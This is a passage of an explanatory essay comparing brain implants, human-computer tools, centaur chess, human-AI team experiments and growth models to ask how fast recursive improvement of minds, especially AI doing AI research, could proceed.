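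Two neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, replied that this leaves out the unconscious control of movement. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they argue that such control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Counting movements such as standing up or recovering from a stumble would raise the total enormously. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that, for conscious tasks, the original argument was "pretty airtight". Research relies largely on conscious thought, so their objection gives little help to anyone hoping to speed it up.

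Angle, the head of Paradromics, also replied, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a detailed photograph to read a number plate of only a few characters. An implant may need many electrodes to recover a simple decision. Angle adds that people want to see and move, and that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for looking at it. Both points support building better implants, in which Angle has a commercial interest. But he accepts that the low rate of human thought undermines the idea that people are held back mainly by slow connections to the outside world.

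Supporters of merging could reply that everyone in these studies was using an ordinary body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain, and that only experiments can show how fast it is. But Jiang doubts that it is many times faster. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold during evolution, but their electrical rhythms have kept much the same timing, perhaps because the brains had to stay coordinated with muscles. A user also has to decide which thoughts to send, because the brain may be preparing several words at once when the person means to say only one.

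Even if the estimate is several times too low, bandwidth alone would not justify merging brains with computers. At 40 bits a second, a perfect implant would be about three times as fast as conversation. Kurzweil's millionfold increase would have to come from what the computer does with the message.

### What an implant could add to a screen

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already objected that healthy people can get most of the benefits of implants without surgery. The eye can send the brain about 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is extremely good at interpreting them. Sending more data through an implant would not make anyone think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved.

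This is a strong objection to an implant that works like a keyboard or a screen, but an implant might also detect things people never type. Jiang lists attention, fatigue, competing plans and the signals brains produce after a mistake. Suppose an engineer is checking a design with an AI assistant, and part of her brain registers that something is wrong before she can say what. The assistant could return to that step immediately. It would need to be cautious, because the signal might concern something else. But if she had to confirm every guess, she would lose much of the time saved.

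Signals sent into the brain might also speed up learning, but Jiang thinks nobody will be able to upload a physical skill. A pianist's brain activity is adapted to her own hands, muscles and senses, so copying it into someone else would not make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract concepts could be written directly into the brain.

Benson-Tilsen proposes a more radical use of implants, in which electrodes would link distant parts of one brain or connect two people's brains. He doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would do much for creative problem-solving, because programmers don't know how to process signals in a way that would be useful to neurons. Other neurons might be able to do this. Long-distance wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. Electronic links are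 also faster than nerve fibres.

He guesses that a major effect would take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000 and tend to kill neurons where the electrodes enter. Linking two people might take about a hundredth as many, close to what is possible now, but he isn't sure that two linked people would be much better at hard problems. One commenter on his essay pointed out that people can already divide up a problem without being wired together. The same commenter expected working memory, stored knowledge and calculation to be the easiest abilities for a computer link to add, and critical thinking to be much harder. Phones and computers already supply much of what would be easiest to add.

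### Which part would be improving

Upgrading an implant means designing and testing a new device, getting permission for a trial, finding volunteers and operating on them. The volunteers then have to learn to use the device. Anyone who already has an implant and wants better electrodes needs another operation, with new risks to the brain. Neuralink was founded in 2016 and began recruiting patients in September 2023. Surgeons implanted its first device in January 2024, and two years later 21 people had one. No regulator has approved the device for general use.

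Software improves much faster. In October 2026, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours with one participant in its speech trial. They built a feature that detects when he is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button. They also let him instruct an agent running on Grok, the AI made by another of Musk's companies. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company has not published detailed data on how accurately or reliably this works.

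The user improves too. The faster typist in BrainGate2 began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the software's design stayed the same throughout and its accuracy remained steady, so much of the gain probably came from the man. But typists eventually reach their limit, and practice at typing would not make each later skill easier to acquire.

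The AI connected to the brain has no such limit in sight. OpenAI expects AI to speed up the development of Merge Labs' devices and to work out what users intend from weak, noisy signals. As AI gets better at this, a few bits from the brain will be able to start more and more work. The joined system would then become more capable every few months even if the person contributed no more than before, though someone using a keyboard could get most of the same gain.

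The brain would be part of the loop only if an implant made its user better at inventing the next one. The trials described here measure communication and control in participants who had lost abilities that most people have. Arbaugh, who had been paralysed for about ten years, has used his implant to return to studying and is now learning neuroscience. He may one day help design a better implant, but his intelligence would be the same as it was before the operation.

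## The case for better tools and organisations

Arbaugh's implant let him study again without making him more intelligent. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, would have counted that as progress. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmenting someone's intellect as increasing their ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. This definition covers any such increase, whether it comes from a better brain or better equipment.

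People have been developing tools and organisations that help them think for thousands of years, including writing, mathematics, universities and then computers. Each helped people to invent more, so supporters of this route argue that intelligence has been improving itself all along, without any change to brains.

### Tools for building tools

Engelbart had set out his approach a year earlier in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to improve the whole system of a person and the language, tools and methods that the person has learned to use. Most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but they can do it in a few minutes with a pencil, Arabic numerals and a method from school. They would probably give up if they had to use Roman numerals instead.

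He also thought a group should first build tools that help it build tools, which he called bootstrapping. A programmer who writes a better text editor can use it to write the next version of the editor slightly faster. Hanson described such loops more generally in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In his terms, one tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Sometimes tool A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve especially quickly.

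Engelbart's laboratory built a working system of linked documents. In San Francisco in 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, interactive text, video conferencing and email. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

Hanson treats the laboratory as a test case because its team understood the most powerful invention of its century years before almost anyone else. If any small group could have raced ahead of the world by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and those usually come from a large community of builders and users.

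Yudkowsky instead explained the failure in terms of "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A better editor could save Engelbart's programmers time at the keyboard, but it didn't improve the brains they used to decide what to build. One laboratory that ran out of money can't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict that it would stall.

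### Improvement across a whole economy

Hanson thinks information leaks too easily for one group to keep most of the benefit of its improvements. Firms copy their rivals, share technical standards and buy parts from each other, so one firm's gain often helps the others. He believes this is the main reason farming and industry spread their gains more evenly than earlier innovations did.

In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies the same reasoning to minds. He estimates that the land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people had organised the city. No one fully understands that organisation. Yet nobody fears that a genius will discover the perfect theory of cities, build one and use the profits to conquer the world, because cities work well when people get a great many details right. Hanson expects minds to improve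 in the same gradual way. The comparison is less convincing for software, because Sotala's digital minds could make many slightly different copies of themselves and keep the best, which is roughly what planners can't do with cities.

Tools and institutions have already changed the pace of growth, which is one advantage they have over emulation and genetic selection. According to Overcoming Bias' *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, the economy grew at a roughly steady exponential rate within each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. From one era to the next, the growth rate doubled six to eight times, a 64- to 256-fold increase. This is evidence about output, not intelligence, and the second shift came thousands of years after the first.

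Several readers of Overcoming Bias cited this kind of history to dispute Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving AI would be something new. One observed that computers already help to design the next generation of computers, and do more of the work each time. Yudkowsky again answered that none of this improves the brain itself. The reader also predicted that the remaining dramatic change would come when people no longer took part in the process and it could run at full speed, which partly supports Yudkowsky.

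Bostrom accepted that networks and organisations might eventually become superintelligent, but he thought they were more likely to make humanity gradually better at solving problems, including how to build smarter machines.

### Licklider's interim

To stay involved, people have to contribute something that machines can't. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider compared the partnership between people and computers to the one between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other. He expected people to set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between.

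In 1957 Licklider tried to record how he spent his working hours. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know within seconds. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, he could have worked nearly seven times as fast. He was the only subject in this study and hoped he was not typical.

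He didn't think the partnership would last, because machines would probably outdo the brain at most things in the end. He had read an estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. If the partnership took five years to develop, that left 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, but he expected those years to be the most creative in history. He had also noticed that the people left in some automated systems were there mainly to do jobs that engineers had failed to automate.

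### Chess with a computer partner

Chess players have already seen this kind of partnership begin and end. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He then proposed that people and computers play as partners, and wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had hoped this would produce the highest level of chess ever played. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each using a computer, and drew 3–3.

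From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines, and players called a mixed team a centaur. Ozymandias (2019), who competed in such events, credits the prize money, $132,000 over eight tournaments, with attracting the best amateurs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first tournament's final 2.5–1.5 against a team that included a grandmaster. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player would normally score about one point in 300 games. Kasparov attributed the result to the amateurs' skill at directing their computers, according to Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*.

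Over the next three years, centaurs outperformed both the best people and the best machines (Shoresh, 2024, *Modeling the Centaur*). By 2014 their lead was small. After 18 of the 29 rounds in that year's Freestyle Battle, centaurs had scored 53.5 points and engines playing alone 42.5 in 96 games against each other, an advantage of about 40 rating points (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). Even that slightly overstated the centaurs' lead, because they had played White, the side that moves first, in 54 of the games. One privately built engine on very fast hardware had an even score against them, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

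People still helped in 2014 by preparing openings, exploiting the known weaknesses of an opposing engine, and comparing several engines when they disagreed. They also wasted time and made mistakes. In one game, a player missed a winning queen check because his engines rated it no better than a draw. His opponent, watching a different engine, had already seen how strong the move was. In a later test described in Nickel's report, the popular engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first.

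According to a passage quoted in O'Nolan's *centaurs of vibe coding*, the tournament's winning team had four people and several computers, and its captain had no official chess rating. Three years later, an engine won a similar tournament and the best centaur came third. In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess in less than a day and then beaten a champion engine. The economics blog Marginal Revolution concluded in *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a chess team.

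In *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), the blog suggested that people might become useful again by arbitrating when several programs as strong as AlphaZero disagreed. By the time of *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program was doing that too. The partnership had lasted about 12 years from the first freestyle tournament, near the low end of Licklider's range.

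*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, explains why a weaker partner can become a burden. Once an engine is much stronger than its user, the user has far more chances to spoil its moves than to improve them. For a while, people could still contribute by choosing and tuning the engines, which took different skills from playing chess.

A weaker partner may still contribute something useful. Shoresh paired a program that imitates human players with a much stronger engine and found considerable potential for the pair to outperform either one alone. But software stood in for the human, so the experiment gives little reason to keep a person on the team.

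### Experiments on people working with AI

Chess engines improved unusually far, and most work is less tidy than chess. To find out whether people add anything elsewhere, researchers need to test the person, the AI and the two together on the same task. If *P* is performance, *H* the human and *A* the AI, the two quantities of interest are

Help to the person = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)

Synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)}

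In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, an AI managed 73 per cent, and people with the AI's help reached 69. The AI improved the people's score by 14 points, but it was more accurate on its own. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73, and the two together 90, an example of synergy, in which the combination does better than either alone.

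Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 such experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks with different scoring systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 where people were better on their own, but that the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Teams tended to perform worse when making decisions and better when creating something, such as a piece of text.

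Those experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with an almost completely different set of studies. This time, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the results.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
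| Separate results | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A gain of 0.53 would lift an average person above about 70 per cent of people working unaided, so the tools clearly help their users. The negative result is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI on its own, and the rest can't show whether the person contributed anything. The effects also varied greatly between studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only about 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

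People added most when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. This seems to support Licklider, but the pattern comes from comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. The researchers want controlled trials before anyone treats it as a rule.

A team can do worse than its better member would alone. In a medical trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Those with access could see its answers but presumably gave them too little weight. The doctors might have compared better with GPT-4 if the cases had also involved examining a patient and deciding what to ask.

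Programmers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, before agents could do much of this work alone, so the slowdown is little guide to the effect of current tools. But the developers' mistake is still a reason to doubt people's estimates of their own gains from newer tools.

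As AI improves, more tasks should resemble the hotel reviews and fewer the birds. But the experiments mostly cover short tasks with clear scores. No trial has compared how well researchers, agents and mixed teams choose research directions, a skill OpenAI's staff still consider their own strength.

### Losing the skill

People who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. For most skills, such as using a slide rule, this hardly matters. It would matter more if researchers lost the judgement they need to check an AI's work, because the errors they missed would pass into the next round of tools.

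Some of the best evidence about experts comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often 19 very experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they examined patients without AI. Before the centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious spots, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI fell to 22.4 per cent. But the study compared different patients at different times, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without the AI.

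Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment, which is stronger evidence of cause, with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam where nobody had a chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and most of the harm in the exam disappeared. The students were learning something new, so the experiment doesn't show that experts forget what they already know.

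AI can also teach people things that nobody knew. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters using selected positions. The grandmasters then became better at solving similar positions on their own. The sample was very small, however, and none of the four would have had a chance against AlphaZero even after the training.

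## How cycle length and returns set the pace

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas became stronger players, but they didn't use that skill to build a better AlphaZero, so the improvement wasn't recursive. The speed of recursive improvement depends on both the gain per cycle and the cycle length. Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, so they leave out cycle length.

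### The growth equation

These models usually start from an equation that Ord writes as

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *A* is capability, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent *r* describes how strongly capability speeds up its own improvement. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, so capability grows by the same percentage every year. This is exponential growth. If *r* is less than 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate, and the percentage falls as time goes on. If *r* is more than 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the equation gives an infinite capability at a definite date. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote.

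The table shows what happens when capability starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year.

| *r* | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | Already infinite at year 10 |

After five years the four cases still look alike, and someone using a rough measure of capability could easily confuse them. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Researchers take the infinite value to mean that the equation must stop applying at some earlier date, though it might describe much of the rise before then.

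Human history may include a long period with *r* above 1. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size over much of the past million years, which corresponds to an *r* of about 2. A larger population produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. Population growth has slowed greatly since the 1960s, so this loop stopped accelerating long before it reached any asymptote.

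### Researchers made of software

The value of *r* depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model that most recent work on AI adapts:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* (delta) is how productive each of them is. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If it is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles progress. The exponent *β* (beta) is greater than 0 and allows for ideas becoming harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

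With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is less than 1, so growth slows. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, had grown.

Software researchers don't need a growing population. Their number depends on how much computing power, *C*, is available and how efficiently each one uses it. If *A* measures that efficiency, then *L* = *CA*, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

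d*A*/d*t* = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

If computing power stays constant, this is the original growth equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates when *λ* is greater than *β*, because the extra researchers gained from each improvement then more than make up for the growing difficulty of the next one. For example, if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 15 per cent. If *β* is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13 per cent.

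This derivation assumes that the software can already do research as well as people can. Progress then lets the same computers run more researchers, but not cleverer ones, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. The same equation would suit Hanson's emulated workers. It fits enhanced people poorly, because a laboratory that becomes twice as good at selecting embryos doesn't get twice as many researchers from the same budget.

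### Are the returns high enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out whether AI has crossed the threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From limited data, they calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

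Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point gained by AI models has recently made engineers about 9 per cent faster. Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with AI after its models had gained 16 points, and 16 increases of 9 per cent multiply to roughly four. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure is likely to be lower. But the estimate is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each point has been rising, so the current figure could be higher than that average.

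Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that treat many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. Simple versions of Jones's model, for example, imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. Both have to rise quickly. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which delays the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

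Tadepalli gives capability and efficiency separate returns and sets the threshold for each at 1. For efficiency in its simplest form, the return is *λ*/*β*, which is above 1 exactly when 1 + *λ* − *β* is. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 per cent mostly reflects missing data.

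The two results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has been recently, when people still did much of the research. Tadepalli asks where growth would eventually lead if capability and efficiency continued to respond to research as they have so far.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from a simulation that includes the rest of the economy. AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and the money from higher output pays for more research. Simulated capability reaches infinity within six years. The six-year figure depends on treating the feedback as continuous, an assumption Ord challenges.

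### Why real loops cannot reach infinity so easily

When a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel that distance. A continuous equation describes steps this short well enough, but in AI research a step can last months or years.

A loop that takes a year completes ten cycles in ten years. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so the total stays finite, however large the gains. With *r* = 2, for example, the continuous equation makes *A* infinite at a finite date. If *A* is instead updated once a year, its number of digits eventually doubles about every year. That is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite at every date.

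Ord's theorem states exactly when a loop with steps can have a vertical asymptote. If *T<sub>n</sub>* is the length of the *n*th cycle and Δ*A<sub>n</sub>* is the capability it adds, there is an asymptote if and only if

- the generation times *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains Δ*A*<sub>1</sub> + Δ*A*<sub>2</sub> + Δ*A*<sub>3</sub> + … add up without bound.

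Infinitely many cycles can fit into a limited period only if their lengths shrink towards zero fast enough. Cycles of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never take more than 2 years in total. Cycles of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also keep getting shorter, but their total length eventually passes any limit.

Larger gains per cycle can't make capability infinite in a finite time if the cycles shorten too slowly. Ord imagines a loop that multiplies capability by 2<sup>*A*</sup> every cycle, with the *n*th cycle taking 1/*n* of a year. Capability grows almost unimaginably fast but has no vertical asymptote. If the *n*th cycle instead takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> of a year, infinitely many cycles fit into about 101 years. Capability then goes to infinity within that time, even if the *n*th cycle adds only 1/*n*.

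Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. In the usual continuous equation, any *r* above 1 leads to such an asymptote, but when improvement happens in steps, accelerating growth normally has none. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. The continuous equation would suggest an approaching asymptote, but this pattern could continue forever without producing one.

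### Solomonoff's chips

Chalmers relayed an old calculation that meets both of Ord's conditions. In it, AI designers double the speed of their own chips in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in 6 months and so on, so speed rises without limit within 4 years.

This is Ord's simplified version of an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the cost of computing halves every four years while only people work on it. A research community then spends a fixed sum every year on artificial computer scientists, who help make computing cheaper, so the same sum buys more of them the next year.

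Solomonoff calculated how long the number of scientists would take to become infinite. If a year's budget could at first buy as many artificial scientists as there were human ones, it would take 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean that the equations have stopped working. He thought infinity "a bit high" but considered growth of at least a hundredfold in 11 years very likely.

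Suppose that chip designers could never get a new generation of chips in less than three months, however clever they became. The first four doublings in speed would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later doubling would take 3 months. By the end of the fourth year, when the original calculation reaches infinity, the chips would be 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed would then rise sixteenfold every year. This growth is still extremely fast, but it is exponential, with a constant doubling time, and would not reach infinity in a finite time.

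Ord thinks such a floor is very likely, because every kind of AI improvement he considers takes some minimum time. An agent can redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but developing a better method for a model's initial training takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. The fast loops can't keep going without the slow ones. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffolding without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of useful changes.

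Ord describes how an explosion might then unfold. While people do all the research, capability grows at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and growth accelerates. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. If each cycle added 10 per cent and the time per cycle fell from a year to a month, annual growth would rise from 10 per cent to 214 per cent and stay there until the ceiling began to slow it.

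This sequence assumes that every cycle adds the same percentage. If each cycle adds the same amount instead, capability rises in a straight line once the cycles stop getting shorter.

The process could be unsafe and hard to manage even without continued acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, a year would bring as much progress as a decade does now. Ord thinks even this could be dangerously fast.

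### The generation time of each route

In 1993 Vinge argued that people had outpaced natural selection by shortening the time it takes to try something out. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection can test changes on living bodies, but people can imagine the results, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected faster machines to make a comparable difference.

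A few slow steps can greatly reduce the speed of a whole loop. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the rest alone had given the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 generations in either case, so the late neutrons made the average generation some 1,200 times longer. The same arithmetic applies to any loop in which a few steps take much longer than the rest, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium.

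Ord applies his analysis only to AI. Extending it to the other routes requires rough estimates of how long each would take to produce a better mind, or a better combination of mind and tool, and put it to work on producing the next one.

| Route | What one cycle involves | Rough generation time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained AI | Training a better model and using it to develop its successor | Months |
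| Emulations altered as adults | Changing a copy and testing it for a year of its own experience | 10 weeks |
| Emulations raised from childhood | Changing how a brain develops and raising the child for 25 years of its own time | 5 years |
| Better tools and organisations | Building a tool and learning to work with it | Months to 5 years |
| Brain implants | Designing a device, testing it in patients and learning to use it | 5 years or more |
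| Biological enhancement | Selecting embryos, then raising and educating the children | 25 to 30 years |

The estimate for trained AI comes from Ord. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra, but a company can work on several models at once, so the time between releases can be shorter than the time it takes to build one.

The times for emulations assume they run at five times human speed, the maximum feasible on hardware like today's according to djbinder's memo. At Hanson's figure of a thousand times human speed, an emulated child could live through 25 years in nine days. Nobody can run either loop yet because no emulation exists.

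For tools, Licklider allowed five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers. A new version of a program can appear in months, but people may need much longer to reorganise their work around it.

The figure for implants is a guess. Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first patient, and an established company should be able to develop a second device faster. The 25 to 30 years for biological enhancement are mostly the time it takes a child to become a researcher.

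### Fifty years at 10 per cent

Suppose every route gained 10 per cent per cycle for 50 years. The table uses cycles of 25 years for biological enhancement, 5 years for implants or slowly changing organisations, and 6 months for trained AI.

| Length of a cycle | Cycles in 50 years | Capability at the end | Multiplication per cycle needed to match 6-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2 | 1.21 times | 117 times |
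| 5 years | 10 | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 6 months | 100 | About 13,800 times | 1.1 times |

Two enhanced generations would raise capability by 21 per cent. To keep up with the six-month route, each generation would have to be about 117 times as capable as its parents.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend most on the assumption of equal gains. If each six-month cycle added 1 per cent instead of 10, capability would rise only 2.7 times in 50 years. A biological route could match that by gaining 64 per cent per generation, which is demanding but no longer absurd. The fast route keeps a huge lead only if its small gains compound into a large one.

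Gains may also shrink as the easy improvements run out. If each gain were half the one before, as in Chalmers's example, the fast route would gain only about 21 per cent in total, roughly what the slow route gets from two steady generations. Yudkowsky outlines an argument for such a "fizzle". In many computing problems, each equal improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last, so an AI that invested its extra ability in further improvement would soon get almost nothing back. On the other side, he argues that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains don't seem to have become drastically harder to improve. But evolution searches very differently from an engineer, so this is weak evidence about how quickly AI researchers will run out of ideas.

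Ceilings could matter even if gains stayed at 10 per cent until they were reached. If no mind could become more than ten times as capable as at the start, the fast route would reach that limit in about 12 and a half years and the slow one in more than six centuries. But the ceilings may differ, so a fast route could stop at a lower level than a slower one would eventually reach. Ord points out that the best possible neural network might fall well short of the best mind that could run on the same computer.

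Every route in the table also starts at the same time, and its cycles stay the same length. Trained AI is already helping to develop its successors, while Schons' central estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s. If that is right, emulations with five-year cycles would complete only about five cycles in the next 50 years. AI developers may be able to shorten their cycles further, which is much harder for biological enhancement.

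What a gain of 10 per cent means depends on the scale. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A player who goes from 2,000 to 2,200 has improved by 10 per cent in Elo but has more than tripled those odds. As Ord notes, chess programs that make linear progress in Elo are also improving exponentially when measured by the odds.

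Some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord considers the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. That time becomes infinite if the system's success rate on a set of tasks reaches 100 per cent, even though the system might still be unable to do anything outside those tasks.

Comparing different substrates is harder still. Researchers measure AI in benchmark scores or the computing power needed to reach them, but they measure embryo selection in IQ points. IQ points only rank people against each other, so an IQ 117 times the average would be meaningless. It would be fairer to compare how much each cycle speeds up the work of improving minds. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to estimate this for AI, but no one can measure it for embryo selection yet, because no child selected for intelligence has grown up to do research.

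## Whether experiments, computing power and institutions hold every route back

Comparing the routes by how much they would speed up research assumes that better thinking speeds it up. Sceptics reply that the main delays in research come from other things, such as experiments, equipment, money and permission. A scientist who can plan an experiment in a second instead of a day gains almost nothing if the experiment takes three months. On this view it hardly matters whether the scientist is an AI, an emulation or an enhanced person, because all three would spend most of their time waiting.

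### Substitutes and complements

For a baker, butter and margarine are substitutes, because more of one makes up for less of the other. Flour and ovens are complements, so a baker whose only oven is full can't bake more bread by ordering more flour.

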